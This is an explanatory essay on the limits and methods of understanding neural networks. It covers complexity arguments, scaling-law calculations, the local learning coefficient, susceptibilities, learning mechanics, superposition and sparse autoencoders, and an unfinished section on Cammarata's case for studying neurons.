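People can also know the laws that govern a system and still be far from explaining its behaviour. Anderson says that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some very cold materials, thirty years before anybody explained it. Researchers who have the equations of a transformer and all its parameters could be in the same position. Anderson thought it all but impossible to build up a complex system's behaviour from its parts, but he expected that working from observed behaviour down to the parts could be fruitful. His argument therefore counts against predicting a new behaviour from the weights alone, but much less against finding out what produced a behaviour that researchers have already seen.

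In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott use this kind of reasoning to argue that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. They argue that networks became powerful by becoming complex, and that complex systems have countless weak, nonlinear connections that produce behaviour not found in any component. They note that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking molecules. Models also often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that the organization matters more than the individual components.

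Hendrycks and Hiscott's best argument is about length. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is about a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model, and they ask why anyone would have needed the model if such an explanation were any good. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they think that much of a model's size is needed for particulars that a summary would leave out. A model is also most likely to do something dangerous in those unusual cases.

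They add that the results so far have been poor. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found a set of components that seemed to carry out one specific task. Those components did less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Another method highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. It gave almost the same pictures after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so it cannot have been explaining what the network learned.

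The argument about length is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can be longer than a paragraph. An airliner's maintenance manuals run to many thousands of pages, and no mechanic remembers them all. But a mechanic repairing the landing gear doesn't need the chapter on the galley, because the galley hardly affects the landing gear. If a network is nearly decomposable, people can understand it from a long manual of short chapters. Otherwise, each chapter would have to refer to most of the others, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right. So we can conclude little from the file size until we know how the network's parts interact.

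I find no such easy answer to the point about odd cases.

Ignoring the 0.01 couplings made the description of the building only 1% less accurate, which is negligible for most purposes. In a network, a coupling that makes almost no difference to ordinary answers might decide a rare one. A description that omits it will pass nearly every test but could get that rare answer wrong, much as testing a typical cubic millimetre of steel gives the right stiffness but doesn't reveal a crack elsewhere.

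### Computational irreducibility

A more radical claim is that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can get their result with much less work than running them step by step. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without working through every day in between. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that trained networks draw on computationally irreducible processes.

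Wolfram's evidence comes from very small systems. In one of them, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours'. Two rules are available, and a grid specifies which one applies at each place and step. Wolfram wanted a pattern that started from a single black cell and died out after exactly 50 steps. He changed the grid at random, one entry at a time, and kept each change unless it made the result worse. This crude form of training succeeded. Different runs found different grids, and most of them worked without any mechanism he could recognise. A person can solve the same problem simply, by using the second rule once in the right place, but random changes normally miss that solution.

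The experiment suggests that a trained system can lack a simple solution even when one exists. Wolfram goes further and expects no general account of what a trained network does, only shortcuts in limited cases. That is a lot to conclude from grids of black and white cells, and he may have missed a mechanism in them.

Even an irreducible process can have simple properties. For example, the last digit of 7,342 × 5,118 is 6 because 2 × 8 is 16, so we can find it without doing the rest of the multiplication. Many questions about a language model also concern only part of its behaviour. A hospital might want to know whether a model uses a patient's postcode when it recommends a treatment, without needing to predict every word of the recommendation. Prediction is hard because there are far too many possible inputs to run them all, even though a single run takes little compute.

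### Why a trained network might have separable parts

The usual reply starts from the fact that networks learn from a world with a good deal of structure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a pendulum, where an equation and a starting point can replace a long list of positions. Training data reflect many such regularities, and a network can answer questions it has never seen only to the extent that it has learned some of them. Networks trained on randomised data may memorise it, but they never learn to generalise. So a network that does well on new questions must contain some structure for researchers to find.

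A learned system's structure may not come in pieces that a person can study separately. A zip file is small because it exploits regularities in the original document, but reading the zip file would not tell a person what the document is about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give zip files as an example of compression that need not bring understanding. They describe the claim that people can understand how networks generalise as a conjecture, and they think mechanistic interpretability is intractable if it is false. They also accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on many faulty rules of thumb.

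Simon uses a story about two watchmakers to give a reason to expect parts. Each watch has a thousand pieces. Tempus builds his in one go, and if the telephone interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, then joins ten of those, and then ten of the results, so he loses very little work when interrupted. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption with each piece, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. (An exact calculation with his numbers gives about two thousand.) Simon suggests that evolution favours systems made of stable parts because the others do not have time to form.

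Training a network is not much like making a watch, because the algorithm adjusts all the parameters together and the network does not fall apart if training stops halfway. A looser version of the argument may still apply, since a partial skill that already reduces errors is likely to survive while later skills build on it. That is a guess, and experiments on real networks are needed to show whether their neurons, or combinations of them, divide cleanly into separate parts.

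Biology is the best evidence that patient work can make sense of organised complexity. Weaver's 1948 list of questions beyond the existing methods included what a gene is and how an organism's genes express themselves in the adult. By 1972, Anderson could cite the reduction of genetics to biochemistry as a case where analysis had transformed a science. Biologists made this progress without a theory of the whole organism because they found a part, the gene, that they could study with some success on its own. Learning what a gene is did not explain how thousands of genes together produce an adult, which is a much harder question.

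### Neuroscience on a computer chip

One way to check a method of analysis is to try it on something whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applying the tools of brain science to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games, and Jonas and Kording could record or change anything in it.

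Engineers have a complete account of this chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding unit is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Students learn the chip one level at a time, and at each level they can ignore most of the detail below. In Simon's terms, the chip is about as decomposable as a complicated object can be.

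Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal. They then disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each into its "on" state, and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A further 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

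The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but it revealed almost nothing about what any of them did. The transistors belong to adders and other general-purpose parts, and none is dedicated to Donkey Kong, though a neuroscientist who got such results from a brain might claim to have found Donkey Kong cells. Some games need a particular part to reach their first frame, and others do not.

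Other methods also gave misleading results. Some transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, just as some cells in the visual system respond to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they displayed had no direct part in setting that brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it wrongly showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Sorting the transistors by their connections produced several "types", although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

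They also tried to summarise the activity of all the transistors with six underlying signals. Some closely matched the chip's clock, which keeps its operations in step, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important features of the processor, but knowing only about them would not help someone work out that the chip adds numbers, or how it does so.

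*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result sobering. Engineers routinely analyse chips in parts, so the result does not show that the chip is too complex for this. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, and one of the faults they identify is that a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating the same sum. It would also have helped to know in advance that processors contain adders and to look for one. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that researchers who tested every module in turn, and then added the wiring, might reach a description that would satisfy an engineer. It adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy at all.

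Neural network researchers have much fuller access to the systems they study than brain scientists have to brains, but Jonas and Kording had the same full access to the simulated microprocessor. Their study is therefore a direct objection to the idea that complete access will produce understanding with enough data.

The more important advantage of network research is control over the task. A researcher can give a language model a thousand prompts that differ in one word, which comes close to the repeated sum that Jonas and Kording wanted. Their most famous result is a less certain guide to networks, because the chip is general-purpose hardware and the program in memory makes Donkey Kong different from Pitfall. A trained network has no separate program, and its parameters hold both its general abilities and its particular knowledge. A part needed only for questions about Portuguese verbs could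 therefore be specific to Portuguese verbs. An ablation (switching off a part to see what changes) cannot by itself distinguish that case from the Donkey Kong transistor, so researchers have to test the part on other tasks and find out what it computes.

### A worm with a wiring diagram

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, is a living system small enough to test part-by-part analysis on. An adult hermaphrodite, the usual sex, has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. There are only 45,451 possible pairs of neurons, but if each neuron could be either on or off, there would be about 8 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

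Studying individual neurons has taught biologists something about the worm. Jonas and Kording note that destroying a single neuron can markedly change the worm's behaviour, and they consider the processor closer to the worm than to a mouse in scale and specialisation. The map of the worm's nervous system has been less useful for prediction than hoped. Three decades after it appeared, they knew of no algorithm for inferring a nervous system's function from its anatomy that did much more than sort cells into types.

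Part of the reason is that the map shows only which neurons are connected. To calculate what a neuron will do, a biologist would also need to know how it responds to each input, which depends on the chemical messengers and electrical properties of each connection. Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that no technique could yet reconstruct these details for every neuron. Real neurons also behave partly at random.

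A neural network's files give the strength and sign of every connection, and its code gives the exact response of every neuron. The worm's map lacks this information, so the worm's unpredictability is poor evidence that networks must be unpredictable too. The processor is the closer comparison, because Jonas and Kording had its complete wiring and the exact behaviour of every transistor, and still could not explain from their measurements how it computes.

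## Measuring a network as a whole, as one measures a material

The closest equivalent to testing a steel specimen is to train small networks, measure each as a whole, and use the measurements to predict how a large one will behave, without knowing what any neuron does.

### Scaling laws

Researchers have had the most success predicting a model's average error, which they call the loss. At each position in a test text, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This value is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, and 4.6 for 1%. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens.

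It would be reasonable to expect the loss to depend in some hopelessly complicated way on every choice a developer makes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that it does not. Within one family of designs, it falls along a smooth curve that depends only on the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. (This is Jamie Simon of Berkeley, not the Herbert Simon of the watchmakers.) Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI drew such curves for language models in 2020. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula

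*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

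Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They then had to decide how to train a much bigger model. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. For about the same computation, it could train a model with a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

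For the smaller model, *N*^α is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. *D*^β is about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. The same calculation for Gopher gives 1.99. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14.4%, against 13.6% for Gopher. DeepMind trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on most tests. Until then, developers had used most of their extra computation for larger networks.

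The constants were less reliable. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recovered much of the original data from a published graph and refitted the formula. It found that the 2022 constants fitted the data poorly and that their stated margins of error were implausibly narrow. The new estimates were *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table compares the two sets.

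| Constants | Model | *E* | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gopher | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2024 | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| 2024 | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Both sets of constants put Chinchilla ahead, and their predictions for its loss differ by only 2%. But with the 2022 constants, unlimited text would lower that loss by 0.163, and with the 2024 constants by less than half that. So the formula can predict the total loss well while its individual constants remain uncertain.

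The constants also depend on the collection of text, how it is split into tokens and the family of designs. No single value of *E* or α holds for neural networks in general, whereas steel has much the same stiffness in a bar or a bridge. Mixture-of-experts models add another complication, because they use only some of their parameters for any one token and the formula has only one *N*. Simon and colleagues note that such models can grow by having more sub-networks, larger ones, or more of them active at once, and that theorists have yet to work out how these interact.

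No one can reliably calculate the exponents of scaling laws in advance for realistic models, so developers have to train a series of small models and fit a curve. Several theories trace the exponents to structure in the training data, while others suggest that the design of the network and the training algorithm matter too. The lack of a predictive theory need not count against scaling laws as measurements. Hooke's law was also observed long before anyone could explain it by the forces between atoms.

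A more serious limit is that the loss is an average over tokens, so a rare failure barely changes it. Suppose a model usually gives the right token a probability of 14%, but once in every million tokens gives it only 0.01%. That failure adds about 0.000007 to the loss. The two predictions for Chinchilla differ by about five thousand times that amount. Similarly, a crack in a bar is hard to find by measuring how much the whole bar stretches. Scaling laws can therefore predict typical performance well, provided the test text resembles the text that matters, but they cannot explain an answer or rule out a rare failure.

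### The local learning coefficient

Two networks with the same number of parameters and the same loss can differ in how precisely training has fixed those parameters. Some parameters can change a great deal without affecting the loss, as long as others change to compensate.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with a network of two parameters. Suppose that changing them by *u* and *v* raises the loss by (*u* + *v*)². Raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount then leaves the loss unchanged. The changes that keep the rise below a small limit ε form a long strip whose width is proportional to √ε. If the rise were *u*² + *v*² instead, they would form a disc with an area of πε. Dividing ε by 100 divides the disc's area by 100, but the strip's area by only 10.

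The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures this rate of shrinking. If *V*(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings that raise the loss by less than ε, then for small ε, leaving out a factor that changes only slowly,

*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For the disc, λ is 1, and for the strip it is ½. In general, each direction in which the loss rises as the square of the change contributes ½, each direction in which it rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and a free direction contributes 0. A lower λ means more freedom. If the loss rises as the square of the change in every constrained direction, a network with *d* parameters has *d* − 2λ free directions, so λ is *d*/2 when training has fixed all the parameters.

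The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Researchers cannot check each direction in a real network's parameter space separately, so they usually change the parameters at random, in small steps that favour a low loss and pull the parameters back towards their trained values. They average the rise in loss over these steps and multiply it by a constant. The average is higher when the loss rises steeply in more directions. Researchers have used this method to identify stages of learning in small transformers and have applied it to models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

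Ji and colleagues doubt that the usual method works properly in large models. In Pythia-1B, an openly available model with a billion parameters, the standard settings moved each parameter by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. This is a bit like measuring a bar's stiffness with a load that bends it permanently. A pull toward the original parameter values strong enough to prevent such large changes swamped the network's own effect on the measurement.

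If a component matters more to a task, its parameters should be more tightly constrained. Researchers studied 144 components at 154 stages of training, using the task of choosing the right closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". They restricted random changes to a region where the predictions stay the same, and compared the results with experiments that switched components off.

Changes in the average steepness of the loss tracked changes in a component's importance to some extent, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 means identical order. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, distinguished individual components better, but it did not track the growth of components that were already part of the bracket mechanism. The model was also not very good at the task, predicting only 59.5% of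 closing brackets correctly at the end of training in the version with four kinds of bracket.

A change in λ during training could warn developers that a network is reorganising itself and help them decide where to look more closely. But they cannot tell from λ what the network has learned or why it gave a particular answer. λ could also be misleading about rare failures, because a parameter that matters for only one input in a million has almost no effect on the average loss and so looks nearly free to vary.

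### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how a network's components respond to a slight shift in the training data, such as a little more computer code or legal text. They call this response a susceptibility, after the physicist's measure of how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a weak magnetic field.

Retraining the network for every shift would be expensive, so they calculate the response from the trained network. As with the local learning coefficient, they make many random changes near the trained parameters. For changes confined to one component, they record φ, the rise in the loss on ordinary text, and Δ*L*, the loss on the shifted text minus the loss on ordinary text. The susceptibility is

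χ = −Cov(φ, Δ*L*)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. In theory, this equals the rate at which the component's average φ would change as the data shifted. The theory assumes an idealised form of training and a very small shift, much as Hooke's law assumes a small strain.

The shift can be as small as making one token more common after a particular stretch of text. If damaging a component tends to make that token less likely, the component probably helps to predict it, and if damage makes the token more likely, the component probably suppresses it. The average response has to be subtracted first, because only the differences between tokens matter.

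Baker and colleagues tried this on a transformer with three million parameters and two layers, each with eight attention heads and no neuron block. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several sources, including patents, emails, code and mathematics problems, and measured every head's response to each token. They then used a standard statistical method to find patterns in the responses, in order of how much variation each accounted for.

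The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads shared it, and it broadly separated the ends of words from the beginnings. The second accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads that earlier experiments had linked to copying repeated phrases from all the others. If a patent has mentioned "Prior Art" once, these five heads help the model predict "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. The same division appeared in all four copies of the network, each trained from a different random starting point. A third pattern was related to closing brackets, though less clearly.

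The method did more than repeat the earlier experiments, many of which had switched heads off. In the cases the team checked, a head's susceptibility to a token had almost no correlation with how much worse the model predicted that token without the head. But the researchers already knew which five heads to look for, and someone who did not might easily have ignored a pattern that accounted for 0.4% of the variation.

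The comparison with the bar also has limits. One stiffness describes every part of the bar, but each susceptibility describes only one component's response to one kind of text, so the result is a large table instead of a constant. Engineers can compare loads in newtons, but "more code" and "more legal text" have no common unit, so it means little if a head responds twice as strongly to one as to the other.

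Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used the responses to group tokens instead of heads. In a model with 14 million parameters, they measured 780,000 tokens and found 510 groups that a person could interpret. One contained opening brackets after the name of a mathematical function, as in "p(n)", and another contained commas in lists of email addresses. About half the groups matched features found in a slightly larger model by a different method, which is good evidence that the groups are not just statistical accidents. The groups also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

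Measuring all 384 attention heads at one stage of training cost about $2,000 for a model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. The larger model is still only about 0.35% of the size of Trinity Large. Baker and colleagues expect no major practical obstacle to measuring models with ten billion parameters. They are less sure that those models' responses will be as easy to interpret, and they accept that nobody properly understands how the settings for the random changes affect the results.

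It is also unclear how well any such measurement carries over from one network to another, as stiffness carries over from one steel bar to the next. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested this by disturbing the training of networks that were learning to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. He tripled the strength of a setting that shrinks the parameters for 200 steps, then let training continue. When he repeated this from the same point, the network responded similarly each time. He then used fifteen summary measurements to pick points in separate training runs that would respond alike. These measurements seemed to do 16% better than the network's loss and the overall size of its parameters, but in 30% of trials partly shuffled measurements did at least as well. This is one researcher's study of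 a toy network, and he did not test susceptibilities. It does show that a measurement that is informative within one training run can be of little use for comparing two.

Of the three measurements, susceptibilities come closest to explaining a single output, because they can indicate which heads support or oppose a particular token, though not what those heads compute. The difficulty in finding rare failures is choosing the test data. If a head matters only when the prompt gives the year as 2024, test data without such prompts will not reveal its importance.

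### Learning mechanics

Simon and thirteen colleagues think that regularities like these will grow into a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which they propose to call learning mechanics. They start from the fact that researchers know a network's design, data, goal and rule for updating the parameters exactly, and can record every number during training. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, and physicists have often dealt with complexity by finding the right quantities to describe a system as a whole.

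One measure of a network as a whole is its sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. Suppose the loss in that direction is ½*sx*², where *s* is the sharpness and *x* is the distance from the minimum. The slope is then *sx*. A training step moves the parameters downhill by the slope times the learning rate η, so *x* becomes (1 − η*s*)*x*. If η is 0.02 and *s* is 90, each step multiplies *x* by −0.8, so the network overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. If *s* is 110, each step multiplies *x* by −1.2, and the network lands further away each time. The boundary between converging and diverging is *s* = 2/η, which is 100 in this example.

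When researchers trained three designs of image network, the sharpness (the maximum curvature of the loss) rose to almost exactly 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there. Theorists can now explain why it stays there but have no good quantitative explanation of why it rises. It stays because oscillations in the weights push the network towards regions where the loss curves less. The result is for training in which every step uses the whole dataset, whereas developers of large models use a small sample at each step.

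Learning mechanics already has a practical use that closely resembles testing a specimen. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, so finding it for a very large model would take many expensive training runs. Theorists worked out how to rescale a network's starting values and learning rates so that the best setting hardly changes with width. Developers can then find it on a small model and use it for the large one.

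Theorists can also solve some simplified networks completely. If a network's output is multiplied by a large enough number, its parameters barely move during training, and the effects of changing them add up. Simon and colleagues compare this "lazy" learning to the elastic stretching of a metal. If the output is multiplied by a small number, the parameters must move far and the network reorganises, much as a metal's internal structure changes when it yields. In one experiment with 200 neurons, a multiplier of 30 left the neurons' weights almost unchanged. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the three directions that mattered for the task.

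The lazy case is the easy one to calculate, but a lazy network does not develop new internal features, so it lacks much of what people want to explain in a language model. Theorists have solved some cases in which features do develop, but each covers only a small part of what real networks do. Simon and colleagues accept that the objects they understand are primitive compared with language models and that closing the gap will take considerable time. They reply that a theory of one part can be useful before there is a theory of the whole, and the method for choosing learning rates supports them. Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues point out that today's networks, and the experiments they allow, are fairly new, which is a reason to keep trying but not evidence of success.

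A more serious doubt is that the theory, even if it succeeded, would leave out the odd cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. Simon and colleagues aim to predict overall statistics and average behaviour, and put less weight on worst-case guarantees. They say the theory should not try to describe everything, which is a sensible way to begin a science.

Proponents of learning mechanics do not expect it to replace mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and think a purely mathematical theory would be too low-level to explain by itself what a network's internal states mean. But such a theory might establish when interpretability researchers can rely on their working assumptions, for example that a function is confined to a few components or that a large computation is built from simpler ones. It might also explain why particular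 mechanisms form during training. In return, interpretability researchers can supply mechanisms for the theory to explain. Neither group yet has a precise definition of a feature, the most basic component.

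## Finding the parts: neurons and features

Researchers have to divide a network in the right places to understand it, whereas an engineer can divide a steel bar into elements wherever it is convenient. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, for example, makes sense as a set of adders and registers but not as thousands of separate transistors. The obvious parts of a language model are its neurons. Much of the field stopped using them as the unit of analysis around 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that this had been a mistake.

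### The cat-and-car neuron

Google's 2014 network InceptionV1 recognises objects in photographs. To find out what one of its neurons does, researchers collect the pictures that give it a high activation, or make it "fire", and look for what they have in common. One neuron, 4e:55, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others presented it as a textbook case of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

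A polysemantic neuron is awkward to work with. If 4e:55 fires, nobody can tell from that alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car, and switching the neuron off might affect the recognition of both.

Neurons in language models looked harder to explain. In 2023 Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a very small language model from 0 to 14 for how well an explanation fitted each one. The median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains that this score means the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

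### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for one concept. In a simple case with three features and two neurons, the pattern for "cat" is (1, 0), the pattern for "car" is (−0.5, 0.87) and the pattern for "teapot" is (−0.5, −0.87), where each pair gives the activations of the two neurons. Drawn as arrows from a common centre, the three patterns point 120 degrees apart.

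If a picture contains several of these things, the network adds their patterns. A later neuron checks for a cat by using the cat's pattern as its weights and outputting zero if the weighted total is negative. The other two checks work the same way.

| In the picture | Stored pair | Cat reading | Car reading | Teapot reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
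| Cat, car and teapot | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that appears alone comes through perfectly. Two that appear together come through at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if the features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures that contain any of them contain more than one. That share rises to 57% if each appears in half of all pictures.

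Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first activates positively for cats and negatively for cars and teapots, and the second activates positively for cars and negatively for teapots. In a real network with a thousand neurons, two patterns chosen at random typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here, so the network could hold many more than a thousand patterns with little interference.

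Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition, though. Suppose two neurons store only two features, with the patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the patterns are orthogonal, so a later neuron can read each feature without interference from the other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

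### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does overlap its features, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train on the first one's activations. Let *x* be the list of activations at one position in a text. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths,

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

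where *e*ᵢ is a list of weights for feature *i*, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding the products, and *b*ᵢ is a constant. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations as a sum of patterns *d*ᵢ, each of length 1, plus a constant list *c*:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

Training adjusts all these weights and constants to make the following loss small:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *s*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

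The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the autoencoder for activating many features or activating them strongly, and the researcher chooses its weight, *s*.

The cat picture shows why the penalty is necessary. The autoencoder could rebuild (1, 0) from a cat strength of 1 alone, or from a cat strength of 3, a car strength of 2 and a teapot strength of 2. Both give zero reconstruction error, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, more sensible answer.

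The sparsity penalty also introduces an error. With *s* = 0.1 and a cat strength of *a*, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + 0.1*a*, which is smallest when *a* is 0.95. The autoencoder's value for the cat feature is therefore slightly below the true strength of 1.

Anthropic applied this method to the small language model whose neurons had scored badly. According to Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, the model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and the team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion sets of activations. The team did most of its detailed work on one autoencoder with 4,096 features.

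The features an autoencoder finds come without labels. To label one, a person or a language model reads the passages where the feature is strongest, proposes a description such as "Arabic script", and ideally checks whether the description predicts the feature's strength on new text. Anthropic's team argued that several of their features had specific effects on the model's output and did not correspond to any single neuron.

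In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it had done the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Its largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude generated text describing itself as the bridge. This was good evidence that the feature affected the model's behaviour. For a while, many people expected the method to produce a complete list of a model's concepts.

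### What the autoencoders missed

The set of identified features was incomplete from the start. Anthropic's autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in Claude's activations unexplained, and about two thirds of the 34 million features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. In the same year, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Replacing those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

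Using more features can split existing features as well as fill gaps. In the one-layer model, a small autoencoder had one feature for Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger autoencoder had three, each for a different kind of Base64 text. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the number of features depends partly on the size of autoencoder the researcher chose.

The penalty can also produce misleading features. Suppose a model represents the word "short" by two patterns at right angles, one for words that start with S and one for the word itself, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between the patterns can rebuild the same activations with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty favours the single feature. The autoencoder may therefore learn a "short" feature that includes the S,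 leaving its "starts with S" feature at zero for "short". Researchers have found this in real language models. An auditor who trusted the "starts with S" label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter.

Features also vary between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,072 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's models, changing only the random starting values. The runs shared only about 30% of their features. Two researchers with different autoencoders could therefore describe the same answer from the model in largely different terms, whereas two engineers would calculate the same stretch for a bar even if they divided it differently.

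The most worrying result came from a control experiment in which researchers trained autoencoders on transformers with random parameters, which had learnt nothing. A language model then labelled the features and tested the labels, and on average the features scored about as well as those from trained transformers. This is possible because even a random network turns each token into its own list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires whenever the text contains "bridge". Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but we can't tell how many from an average score.

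Confidence in the method declined. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God. Using the features for practical work such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

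Cammarata now thinks researchers should not have abandoned neurons. In the essay that Goodfire, an interpretability company, published on 15 October 2026, he argues that he and others misread the evidence for superposition, beginning with neuron 4e:55.

He now describes it as a detector of V shapes, such as those in a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics, pool-table corners and the pointed front of a high-speed train also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours.

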